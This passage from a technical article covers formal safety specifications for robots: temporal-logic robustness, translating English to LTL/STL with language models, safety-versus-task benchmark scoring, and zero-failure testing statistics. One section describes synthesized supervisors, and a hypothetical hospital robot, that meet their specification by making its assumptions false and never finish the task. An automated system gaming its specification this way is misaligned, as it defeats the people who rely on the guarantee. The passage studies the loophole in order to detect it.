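| Task margin (m) | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

The safety part is an "always" formula, so its robustness is the smallest safety margin, +0.2, from the fourth reading. The task part is an "eventually" formula, so its robustness is the largest task margin, also +0.2, from the last reading. The two parts are joined by "and", so the robustness of the whole run is the smaller of the two values, +0.2.

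Suppose instead that the robot stops 0.7 m from the goal. The last task margin becomes −0.2, which is still the largest in its row. The safety part remains at +0.2, so the robot was safe, but the run as a whole scores −0.2 because the robot failed its task.

The score for `F[0,90] (goal ≤ 0.5)` depends only on distance, so a robot that reaches the same spot after 30 s or after 89 s gets the same score. Tumova and colleagues call this measure space robustness and distinguish it from temporal robustness, which measures how much delay a run could tolerate.

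Clause 1 shows a more serious problem. In a collision the gap is zero, the lowest it can be, and "or" takes the larger of the two values. A robot that hits someone at 1 m/s therefore scores zero, as does one that brushes against them at 0.1 m/s. If the clause instead required a gap of at least 1 cm, both collisions would score −0.01, which has the right sign but still ignores the speed of the impact. The formula also compares metres with metres per second, which is also a problem when ranking recorded runs.

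### Patterns, structured English and language models

Many robot missions need the same few formulas. In *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) collected 245 written mission requirements from robotics papers and derived from them 22 patterns, each with a formula to fill in. They then tested the patterns against 1,251 existing mission formulas and found that the patterns could produce 1,154 of them (92%).

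One of their examples shows why a catalogue is useful. "The robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" doesn't specify whether the order matters. If the kitchen has to come first, an expert might write `F (kitchen ∧ F office)`. But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. Adding the condition `¬office U kitchen` excludes that run. The catalogue lists the two versions as separate patterns, "sequenced visit" and "ordered visit", with sample runs that satisfy or violate each, so the engineer has to choose between them.

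The hospital's clause 2 resembles the pattern for avoiding a place, clause 4 fits the pattern for visiting one, and clause 6 fits the pattern for reacting to an event. But the patterns are written in LTL and a related logic, neither of which has clocks, so the engineer still has to add the 5, 20 and 90 seconds. Menghi and colleagues mention that others have extended earlier catalogues of patterns for software so that they cover real time.

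Their tool, PsALM, lets users combine patterns by writing in structured English, which restricts them to fixed sentence types. NASA's requirements tool FRET uses the same idea. The engineer fills in slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and the tool generates the formula. Clause 6 in roughly that form would read, "When something has obstructed it for 20 seconds, the robot shall within 5 seconds call a porter or take another route."

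Language models can translate ordinary English into formulas. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) measured how often translators produce a formula equivalent to the intended LTL formula. A separate program checked equivalence, so a correct formula counted even if it looked different from the reference. The first of the three test sets has 678 instructions for a robot that runs errands, such as fetching objects and taking photos. The second has 1,992 sentences about colours, which translate into complicated nested formulas, and the third has 599 commands for a rover in a mine.

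| Translator | Errands | Nested formulas | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The researchers' translator is small enough to run on a robot and takes about a second per errand or rover command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. For those two test sets, it answers fixed questions instead of writing text. Given "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it determines whether the instruction includes a place to visit and a place to avoid, and which places they are. A program then assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always grammatical LTL, but it can have the wrong meaning. The researchers also tried 20 small general-purpose models without further training, and none exceeded 57.5% on any test set.

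Even at the best of these accuracies, a person still needs to review the formulas. If errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 would get all six hospital clauses right about 84% of the time at its mine-rover accuracy and about 57% at its accuracy on errands. The hospital clauses may also be harder than the test sentences, since most contain times or distances. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on translation covers LTL and similar logics, whereas a translator for STL also has to handle physical units, thresholds and time scales.

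The propositions are another source of error. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing translators handled the logical structure with high accuracy but had trouble connecting it to a particular environment. For the hospital robot, `G ¬ward` is useless if `ward` refers to the wrong rectangle on the map.

### Well formed and still wrong

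*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) shows that a grammatically correct formula can still have the wrong meaning. Its translator automatically checks every formula for contradictions, which no run can satisfy, and tautologies, which every run satisfies. On requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and robotics, 86% of the translations passed both checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Larger models now translate far more accurately, but whichever model writes a formula, passing these checks doesn't show that it has the right meaning.

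Two sensible clauses can contradict each other. If the pharmacy sends the robot to an address inside a closed ward, the specification contains both `G ¬ward` and `F ward`. Tautologies are harder to notice in use, because the robot always satisfies them.

Sometimes a run satisfies a formula only because the "if" part never came true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Clause 6 is true of every trip on which nothing blocks the robot for 20 s, so a thousand such trips provide no evidence that the robot would ever call a porter. A typing error can prevent the clause from ever applying, for example if the robot always stops half a metre short of people and someone enters 0.2 m instead of 2 m as the distance at which something counts as in the way.

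Robustness makes this worse because a clause can score high without ever applying. If the corridor ahead is clear for 8 m throughout the trip, the condition "less than 2 m ahead" fails by 6 m, so clause 6 scores at least +6. A simple way to detect vacuous passes is to replace the "then" part with something impossible and check the recording again. If the recording still passes, the clause never applied.

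A translation can also reverse an "if … then". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) found that language models often translated requirements well but often reversed the implication in one of them. Reversing clause 6 would mean that the robot calls a porter only if something has blocked it, so a robot that never calls anyone would satisfy the clause.

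None of the automatic checks catches a reversed implication arrow, because the resulting formula is neither a contradiction nor a tautology. Testing each formula on short invented runs whose verdicts people already agree on helps, and English and Walker's benchmark includes sample runs for this purpose. The formula can also be translated back into English for a domain expert to read, as Quansah and Bonnah's system does.

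An invented run also shows a gap in clause 3. A robot creeping along at 3 cm/s is not `still`, so it could take a minute to pass through a doorway without violating the formula. Dropping `still` would close this gap with little downside, since a robot at full speed gets through a doorway in about two seconds.

Finally, some formulas are satisfiable, but no robot can guarantee them. A specification is realizable if some policy satisfies it whatever people and hardware do within the stated assumptions. Without assumption B, the 90-second deadline would not be realizable, although many runs would satisfy it.

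Joining the hospital's six clauses with "and" would lose their order of priority, which settles conflicts between them. For example, if people box the robot in for 6 s while it is crossing a doorway, which assumption B allows, the robot cannot satisfy both clause 1 and clause 3. The clauses therefore have to remain six separate formulas, with their order recorded alongside.

### Supervisors that break their own assumptions

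Even a realizable specification can produce a useless robot. *Realizability Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026, examines supervisors, the programs that choose a robot's next action, such as moving, grabbing or putting something down. A synthesis tool generated them by treating each specification as a game between the supervisor and its surroundings, and searching for a strategy that would meet the requirements whenever the surroundings satisfied the assumptions.

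In one simulated task, the robot had to fetch butter and bread from a kitchen and put them on a dining table. Any action might fail, and if every attempt failed forever, no supervisor could finish the job. The researchers therefore tried assuming that repeated attempts eventually succeed. They gave each action a flag that turned on when the robot attempted it and turned off only when an attempt succeeded. The assumption ruled out runs in which a flag stayed on forever without another success.

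The tool reported that this specification was realizable and produced a supervisor that never finished the task. The supervisor left a move unfinished, never attempted to move again, and kept repeating the action for putting an item down. An action can succeed only if the robot attempts it, so the flag for moving stayed on forever and the assumption became false. The requirement to finish applied only while the assumptions held, so the supervisor met its specification.

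This happened in all 44 trials, which covered two encodings of the robot's actions and 22 variable orders. The researchers found the same fault when they added doors to the simulation and in a model of a drone's flight task. Removing the flags did not help in the delivery task, because no supervisor could then guarantee success. The robot had to log each failed move before trying again, and those pauses were acceptable under the assumption, so every move could fail without violating the assumption.

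A different formulation avoided the fault. It required the supervisor to keep either reaching the goal or encountering a failed action. With this wording and no flags, the tool generated working supervisors in all six of the paper's comparisons, from a coffee machine to the drone. But the requirement is weaker, because it guarantees that the robot reaches its goal only if the failures eventually stop.

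The researchers check for such faults twice. Before synthesis, they can replace the supervisor's requirements with an impossible goal and use the tool to test whether the supervisor can still win the game. If it can, it must be winning by making the assumptions false, so the specification contains a loophole.

After synthesis, an auditing program examines the supervisor as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each possible step. It checks that each action leads to exactly one reported outcome and that no state is a dead end. It then looks for traps, which are loops of states from which no path leads to the goal. If the audit confirms a fault, the software stops before producing a program for the robot.

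Every trap occurred in a specification that the earlier check had flagged, or would have flagged, as having a loophole. However, several flagged specifications produced sound supervisors, so rejecting all of them would be too strict. The audit confirms that a path to the goal exists from every state the supervisor can reach, but the robot might still loop forever without taking it.

The hospital specification has a loophole of the same kind. Assumption B limits how long things are in the robot's way, but the robot can influence this because it chooses its own path. It could drive up to a parked trolley, wait behind it for 21 s and then call a porter. Clause 5 permits the wait because something is in the way, and the call satisfies clause 6. But the wait makes assumption B false, so the 90-second deadline no longer applies. An engineer would be unlikely to program this on purpose, but a tool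 that accepts any policy satisfying the formulas could produce it. Assumption B should therefore count an obstruction only while the robot has no clear path around it.

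## Judging recorded runs on safety and task together

Once the clauses are formulas, a program can judge the hospital robot from recordings of its trips. The work has four steps:

1. Record the signals that the formulas mention. Clause 1 needs the robot's speed and its gap to the nearest person or object, clause 2 needs the robot's outline on the map and the times when each ward closed, and clause 6 needs the log of calls to porters.
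2. Select the clauses that apply to the trip.
3. Evaluate each of those clauses over the whole recording.
4. Report the safety result and the task result separately, and then how often the robot achieved both on the same trip.

Harper and colleagues do this with an ordinary database and an add-on for maps. The database stores every vehicle's position and heading at each time step, the add-on measures distances and overlaps, and each assertion is a query. The queries can run during a simulation and stop it after a serious violation, or run afterwards on the stored data.

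The deadline formula is true whenever one of the hospital's assumptions fails, even if the medicine is late. An evaluator should therefore count the trips on which the medicine actually arrived within 90 s, and separately list those on which an assumption failed.

### Four outcomes instead of one success rate

A run can pass or fail on safety and pass or fail on the task. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, report all four combinations. For the hospital robot they might look like this:

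| | Task achieved | Task not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **No safety violation** | Safe success: it arrives after 80 s and touches nobody | Safe failure: it stands in an empty corridor for 40 s and arrives late |
| **Safety violation** | Unsafe success: it brushes against a visitor while moving and arrives after 65 s | Unsafe failure: it drives into a trolley and gets stuck |

A success rate counts safe and unsafe successes together, so it can be almost meaningless as a measure of safety. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal among pillars. A collision doesn't end the run, so the arm can pass straight through a pillar, and the success rate stays near 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of its runs.

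A violation rate can also make a policy look better than it is. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, warns that a policy may get a low rate by rarely acting, or by failing before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. A likely example comes from *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), whose system turns an instruction into an STL formula and plans an arm's movements to satisfy it. The paper compares this system with SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. On seven tasks that combined several kinds of requirement, each system broke a requirement once, so both had a violation rate of 14%. STeP completed the other six tasks without a violation, while SmolVLA completed none.

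Torshizi and colleagues published the rates of task success, violation and safe success, and the remaining outcomes follow by subtraction. Across the 49 tasks, STeP had 39 safe successes, 4 unsafe successes, 6 unsafe failures and no safe failures. SmolVLA had 7 safe successes, 10 unsafe successes, 16 unsafe failures and 16 safe failures. The comparison somewhat favours STeP because STeP read object positions directly from the simulator. Some requirements set deadlines or the order of steps, so a violation was not always dangerous.

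Lyu and colleagues built 66 simulated tasks for robot arms around hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and narrow gaps. They published all four outcomes for four learned policies:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

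The weakest policy, ACT, was also the most dangerous. A violation occurred in 54% of its failures, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-oft's.

### Three gaps and three styles of overtaking

The verdict on a run can also depend on what the evaluator assumes about the robot's plan. Harper and colleagues tested their check for a safe overtaking distance in the driving simulator CARLA, on a straight stretch of a road in Bristol. A car drove at a constant 25 mph and overtook a parked vehicle while another car came towards it at the same speed. The overtaking car followed the same path in all three runs, and only the oncoming car's starting point changed.

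The overtaking car began to cross the centre line when the oncoming car was 76.43, 58.33 or 35.63 m away. It got past safely at the largest distance, came within a metre of the oncoming car at the middle one, and hit it head-on at the smallest.

The researchers calculated the gap required for each of three styles of overtaking, which differ in how sharply the car pulls out and cuts back in. They then compared each required gap with the actual gap.

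| Run | Actual gap | If relaxed | If nominal | If aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.43 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.33 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.63 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The car's preset path was roughly nominal, and the nominal check gives sensible results for all three runs. But Harper and colleagues set up the experiment as an outside tester would, without access to the car's plan. A tester who assumed aggressive driving, which needs a gap of only 40.02 m, would pass the near miss, while one who assumed relaxed driving would fail even the safe run. Three runs along one path can't show how often either mistake would happen on real roads.

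The comparison of gaps can also identify a car that is too timid. Harper and colleagues divide overtaking situations into four zones by the ratio of the actual gap to the required one:

- **Zone A:** the gap is too short, so overtaking is unsafe.
- **Zone B:** the gap is just long enough, but near misses can happen, so this zone serves as a safety margin.
- **Zone C:** overtaking is safe and makes good use of the road.
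- **Zone D:** the two cars would stay more than 2.5 s from a collision throughout, so a decision not to overtake would be needlessly cautious.

A performance check then tests whether the car operates in zone C. A car that switches from a relaxed to a brisker manoeuvre needs less road, which can move it from zone A to zone C and let it use gaps it would otherwise have to refuse. Brisk driving also carries risks, including the reactions of other drivers, so the researchers recommend the least aggressive manoeuvre that reaches zone C. Clause 5 is a simpler performance check for the hospital robot.

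### An overtaking manoeuvre that went wrong after six seconds

A check at the start of a manoeuvre can't detect a danger that appears later. Harper and colleagues' second experiment used a public video of a human driver who pulled out to overtake but had to abandon the attempt because a dip and a slight bend had hidden an oncoming vehicle.

An object detector located the vehicles in each frame, and the researchers estimated distances from how wide the vehicles appeared. The video gave no speeds, so they assumed that everyone was driving at the speed limit, which was 60 mph for the car and the oncoming vehicle and 50 mph for the goods vehicle in front. They gave each of the two approaching vehicles a "danger space" as long as its stopping distance, which comes to about 71 m at 60 mph by their formula. They then checked four conditions in every frame:

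1. The goods vehicle is outside the car's danger space.
2. The oncoming vehicle is outside the car's danger space.
3. The car is outside the oncoming vehicle's danger space.
4. The two danger spaces do not overlap.

About six seconds into the manoeuvre, the oncoming vehicle came into view and the verdict changed from "pass" to "fail". According to the article's text, all four checks failed at that point, but its results table shows failures only for the three that involve the oncoming vehicle. Those three failed together because the vehicle was already close. If it had been visible from the start, the overlap check would have failed first and given the driver some warning. The light rain and the vehicle's small size in the picture also made the verdict return to "pass" for a few frames before it settled on "fail".

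The passes in the first six seconds showed very little. No oncoming vehicle was in view, so three of the checks had nothing to measure and passed by default, as clause 6 does on a trip without obstructions. Harper and colleagues fix this by counting only the visible stretch of road as clear. The hospital robot needs the same rule at corridor corners.

### Twenty-seven scores for robot arms

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of scoring to thousands of runs. They used two existing VLA benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), without changing the tasks or the definitions of success. They recorded extra signals during each run and scored safety afterwards with STL formulas. They tested 24 policies, three of them on both benchmarks, for a total of 27 entries. In all the tasks, a robot handles objects with no people present, so the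 results are better evidence about the method than about how a delivery robot would behave.

The clauses belong to eight families:

| What the clause limits | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N | Same |
| Peak force in any monitored contact | 200 N | Same |
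| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm | Boundary between touching and pushing |
| Tilt of an object during transport | 15° | Cautious stand-in for spilling |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | Sign of a failing grip before an obvious drop |
| Torque in a joint | 87 N·m | Torque cap of the robot |
| The arm touching itself | Never | No degrees of violation |

Fan and colleagues required every limit to come from a standard, a hardware limit, a physical reference or an earlier benchmark, not from the behaviour of the policies under test. They present the limits as stand-ins for use in simulation, not as certified safety limits.

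Some tasks require the robot to break a clause. For instance, it can't put a bottle into a wine rack without tilting it. Each task therefore has tags that describe what it involves, and each clause has a rule for which tags it needs and which switch it off. The same rules apply to every policy, so an evaluator can't make an exception for one they favour. But a clause that is switched off stays off for the whole run, even if only one part of the task conflicts with it, so the check can miss a violation in another part.

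On the tabletop tasks, fifteen policies had success rates above 90%, yet 18–28% of their runs broke at least one clause. In the kitchen, 38–56% of each policy's *successful* runs did. Fan and colleagues published the rates of success, safety and unsafe success, which are enough to work out all four outcomes. Two of the kitchen policies show why all four matter:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
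|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% |

Xiaomi's policy completes the task safely almost twice as often as GigaWorld's, and about the same share of its successes are unsafe (46%). GigaWorld's policy looks better if judged only by total safe runs (52.0% against 50.1%) or only by unsafe successes, of which it has far fewer, but more than half of its safe runs are failures. Neither policy would be acceptable in a setting where these violations mattered.

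Fan and colleagues also checked whether any policy looked safe because it did nothing, by counting the safe failures in which the robot never touched anything. The share of such failures was zero for 70 of the 81 combinations of policy and task suite, and never above 7.2%. For a delivery robot, the equivalent check is to measure how far it drove.

A violation may sometimes be due to the task or the clause rather than the policy. In the task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a clause. Either the task requires hard contact or the clause's limit is too strict for it, and the scores alone don't show which.

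Results from the two benchmarks for robot arms conflict on whether more capable policies are safer. Lyu and colleagues found that the policy with the highest success rate was also the safest, but their table covers only four policies. Fan and colleagues found only a weak link between success and safety within each suite of tasks. On the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's policy ranked first for success but sixth of nine for safety. Fan and colleagues' result is the better guide because it covers more policies, and it means that a high success rate does not show that a policy is safe.

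### Measuring how bad a violation was

A pass-or-fail verdict treats a contact force of 201 N the same as one of 500 N. Fan and colleagues therefore add a severity index. For each clause they choose a level that counts as severe, usually twice the limit, and calculate

severity = (measured value − limit) ÷ (severe level − limit),

with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. With a limit of 200 N and a severe level of 400 N, a force of 201 N scores 0.005, 300 N scores 0.5 and 500 N scores 1. If the arm touches itself, the run scores 1 automatically. Each run gets the score of its worst clause, and the policy's index is the average over all runs, including the safe ones, which score 0.

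Policies ranked by their rate of unsafe successes can change places when ranked by severity. In the kitchen, the policy π0 had fewer unsafe successes than its successor π0.5 (12.3% against 19.8%) but a much worse severity index (0.318 against 0.195).

The index would also fix the hospital's clause 1, whose robustness is zero for a collision at any speed. Suppose collision severity depends on the robot's speed at contact, with a limit of 0.02 m/s and a severe level of 1 m/s. Brushing against someone at 0.1 m/s then scores 0.08, and hitting them at full speed scores 1.

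Dividing by a different scale for each clause makes newtons, degrees and seconds comparable, but equal scores don't necessarily mean equal harm, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. If the doorway clause has a limit of 5 s and a severe level of 10 s, a robot that blocks a doorway for 10 s gets the same score as one that hits a patient at full speed. The hospital should therefore report severity clause by clause and keep its specification's order of priority.

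The index also doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. Lyu and colleagues measure this separately by adding up the time a robot spends in violation or inside a warning margin around each limit. In one of their runs, an arm lifted a pot successfully and crossed a forbidden boundary only briefly, but it spent 62% of the run in violation or inside a warning margin. Similarly, a hospital robot that passed every patient with a centimetre to spare would commit no violations but could spend much of its time inside the margin.

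### Robots that have to find their way

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) is a comparable study of navigation. It tested six published agents that follow written directions, such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table", through simulated buildings. A run succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal. Each agent made 1,839 runs, and between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful ones, depending on the agent, included contact with a wall or furniture.

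The results also depend heavily on how the simulator handles an agent that walks into a wall. The usual setting lets the agent slide along the wall and keep going, but the simulator can also be set so that the wall blocks it. The contact-free success rates below are derived from the published figures for sliding.

| Agent | Success with sliding | Successes that include contact | Contact-free success | Success with blocking |
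|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 56.8% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 41.7% | 37.7% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 40.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 38.5% | 34.4% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 40.9% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 41.5% | 12.9% | 10.4% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate when sliding is allowed, but it ranks fourth for contact-free success and third when walls block it. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed stated which setting they used.

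In this study, "contact" means only that the simulator had to shorten a movement that would have left the free floor space. Nothing in the buildings moves, and the benchmark does not measure impact force, so the results are closer to a test of static safety than of the passive safety that the hospital requires. *RT-Safe* (2026) uses a broader definition, in which a run is a safe success only if the agent arrives without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard.

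A robot can complete its task without touching any obstacle and still be careless. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) placed different obstacles at the same spot on the same route, so that a robot passed a baby in one run and a rubbish bin in another. They measured how far away the robot stayed and how slowly and smoothly it moved, to check whether it was most cautious near living things, less cautious near fragile objects and least cautious near sturdy ones. Their index of agreement with this order runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (perfect agreement).

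The best group of systems used a language model to write a navigation program. Of their successful runs, 95–99.5% were free of collisions, but none of the systems scored above 0.493 on the index. When the researchers asked one of these models only for suitable distances and speeds, its answers followed the expected order almost perfectly (0.98). The answers correctly showed which obstacles called for caution, but the robot's motion did not reliably reflect this. Checking the runs against the hospital specification would not reveal the problem either, because the specification has no clause about passing people slowly.

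### Training a quadcopter to satisfy formulas

Scored recordings can also be used for training. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA to fly a simulated quadcopter through warehouses. Each flight had a natural-language instruction to visit target regions in a given order, and a separate STL formula about the drone's position over time. A monitor sorted recorded flights by whether they satisfied each formula. The VLA first learned to imitate flights that did. It then learned from 13,494 pairs of flights with the same task and similar starting conditions, where one flight satisfied the formula and the other violated it.

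| Formulas in the test | Formula satisfied, before → after | Task success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% → 82.0% | 90.5% → 89.0% |
| Familiar structure, new numbers | 50.0% → 74.8% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% → 82.0% | 89.3% → 87.5% |

Formula satisfaction rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, while task success fell by at most 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues don't report how often a flight achieved both, but their figures set bounds on it. In the first row, 18% of the trained policy's flights violated the formula and 11% failed the task, so at least 71% satisfied the formula and completed the task. Before training, at most 41.3% did both. By the same calculation, the share doing both rose by at least 17 points in the second row and 12.7 in the third, so the policy did not gain compliance simply by giving up on the task. However, the formulas were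 randomly generated limits on position and time, and many would have nothing to do with safety.

The researchers also trained a policy to maximise robustness directly. With the stronger of two settings, its average robustness on the familiar formulas was 2.33, against 0.81 for Logic-VLA. But it satisfied the formula less often than Logic-VLA (78.8% of the time), completed only 45% of its tasks, and its lowest score on any flight was −5.79, against −1.62. Large margins on some flights had raised the average despite violations on others. An evaluator who reports average robustness should therefore also report the share of runs that pass and the lowest score.

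### When the limits or the checker change

People choose the safety limits, and a different choice can change the results. Fan and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same runs with different limits. With the standard limit of 200 N, an average of 46% of successful kitchen runs were unsafe. That average rose to 71% with a limit of 100 N and fell to 26% with a limit of 500 N. The percentage of unsafe successes is therefore hard to interpret without the limits used to calculate it.

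Rankings were more stable. Under six moderate changes to the limits, the top policy stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. That figure overstates the stability, because in 33 of the 90 the change had no effect on any score. In the other 57, the top policy stayed the same 39 times. In all five suites of tasks, raising the force limit to 500 N changed which policy ranked as safest. The best protection is to set the limits before seeing any results, as Fan and colleagues did, and to publish the scores under several alternative limits.

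Two programs can also give different results on whether a violation happened. Some navigation software infers contact from a failure to move, so Pham and colleagues compared that method with the simulator's own collision signal. For ETP-R1, the simulator's signal found contact in 41.7% of successful runs, while the movement-based method found it in 6.4%. The movement-based method works well for finding stuck robots, but it misses most contacts when an agent slides along a wall, because the agent is still moving.

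Checkers also differ in whether they count a robustness of exactly zero as a pass. Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both do, which is harmless for most formulas. But every collision scores exactly zero on the hospital's clause 1, so a checker with this convention would record every collision as safe. For that clause, the program should evaluate the formula as true or false instead of relying on the sign of its robustness.

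## How much test runs can show

Suppose a hospital has watched its robot make 200 test trips without breaking a safety clause, and wants to know how often the robot will break one in service. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. A robot that fails on one trip in 500 would get through 200 trips without a failure about two times in three.

### The bound from zero failures

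Assume that every trip has the same probability *p* of a safety violation, and that the outcome of one trip doesn't affect the others. One trip is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trips are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^n. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, the engineer rules out every value that would produce a clean series less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

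(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Test trips | Driving time at 90 s a trip | Limit after no failures | Limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 minutes | 14% | 22% |
| 200 | 5 hours | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 30,000 | 750 hours | 0.010% (1 in 10,000) | 0.016% (1 in 6,300) |

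The 95% describes the test rather than the robot, and means that a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass one time in twenty.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 trips is a modest target for a machine that drives among patients. At 100 trips a day, the robot would still break a safety clause about once every 100 days. Demonstrating that rate takes a month of driving day and night, and demonstrating a rate of one in a million would take more than eight years.

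Task clauses are much easier to test because hospitals can tolerate more failures. If one late delivery in 20 is acceptable, 59 punctual trips in a row are enough to show that the robot does its job, and it can make them in an hour and a half. After those trips, its safety violation rate could still be as high as 5%.

Counting decisions instead of trips doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. The robot makes 30,000 decisions in 25 minutes, but each trip contains 1,800 decisions, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 trips corresponds to about 1 in 18 million decisions. Demonstrating that rate takes 54 million decisions, which still requires 30,000 trips. Consecutive decisions are also too similar to count as independent tests. Whole trips can also lack independence. If a simulator replays 30 scenarios 1,000 times each and each scenario always produces the same result, the engineer has only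 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%.

### Failures, updates and new surroundings

After one failure, the engineer finds the value of *p* that gives a 5% chance of one failure or none. This raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 trips. The engineer also has to fix the number of trips in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 trips, and add another 17,400 only if they see one failure. A robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extra trips give it a second chance to pass.

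Engineers who see a failure usually repair the software. The repaired program is a different policy, so strictly speaking its count of test trips starts at zero. An engineer may be able to argue that an update to the porter-calling function can't have affected braking, and keep the earlier trips as evidence about braking. But that argument relies on knowledge of how the software is built, which the test results don't provide.

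Moving the robot can invalidate the count of clean trips even if its software stays the same. Suppose it fails once in every 200 times it meets a bed, and never otherwise. In a hospital where it meets a bed on 1% of its trips, it fails once in 20,000 trips. If it moves to a surgical wing where it meets a bed on 40% of its trips, it fails once in 500. The 30,000 clean trips at the first hospital were good evidence of how reliable the robot was there, but not of how reliable it would be in the surgical wing.

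The bound also assumes that the checker detects every failure. If it catches only 15% of failing runs, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 20/*n*. The movement-based contact detector in Pham and colleagues' tests had roughly this detection rate for one agent.

### Two classic calculations

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot practically establish the reliability of software for uses such as flight control. Such software is usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A system that meets the strictest version, 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure gives only a crude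 estimate of the rate.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether repeated testing and repair could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rate as engineers remove bugs, then use the curve to predict the latest version's failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the flight-control standard, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Each remaining bug appears less often than the one before, so it takes longer to find.

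The hospital robot's target is far less strict. On the same curve, reaching a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 trips would take 11 repairs, and the robot would have to drive for only about 60 hours to reveal the last bug. Testing and repair can therefore be a practical way to reach a moderate failure rate. But a robot's bugs may not follow a curve fitted to a different program, so confirming the rate would still take 30,000 trips without a failure.

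*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied similar statistics to self-driving cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 rate for American drivers of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
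| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row comes from the 3/*n* bound, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. Over the distances in the last row, a test has a four-in-five chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. For a 5% reduction in deaths, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover the shortest distance in the deaths column and about 500 years to cover the longest. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

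### What 270 million driverless miles show

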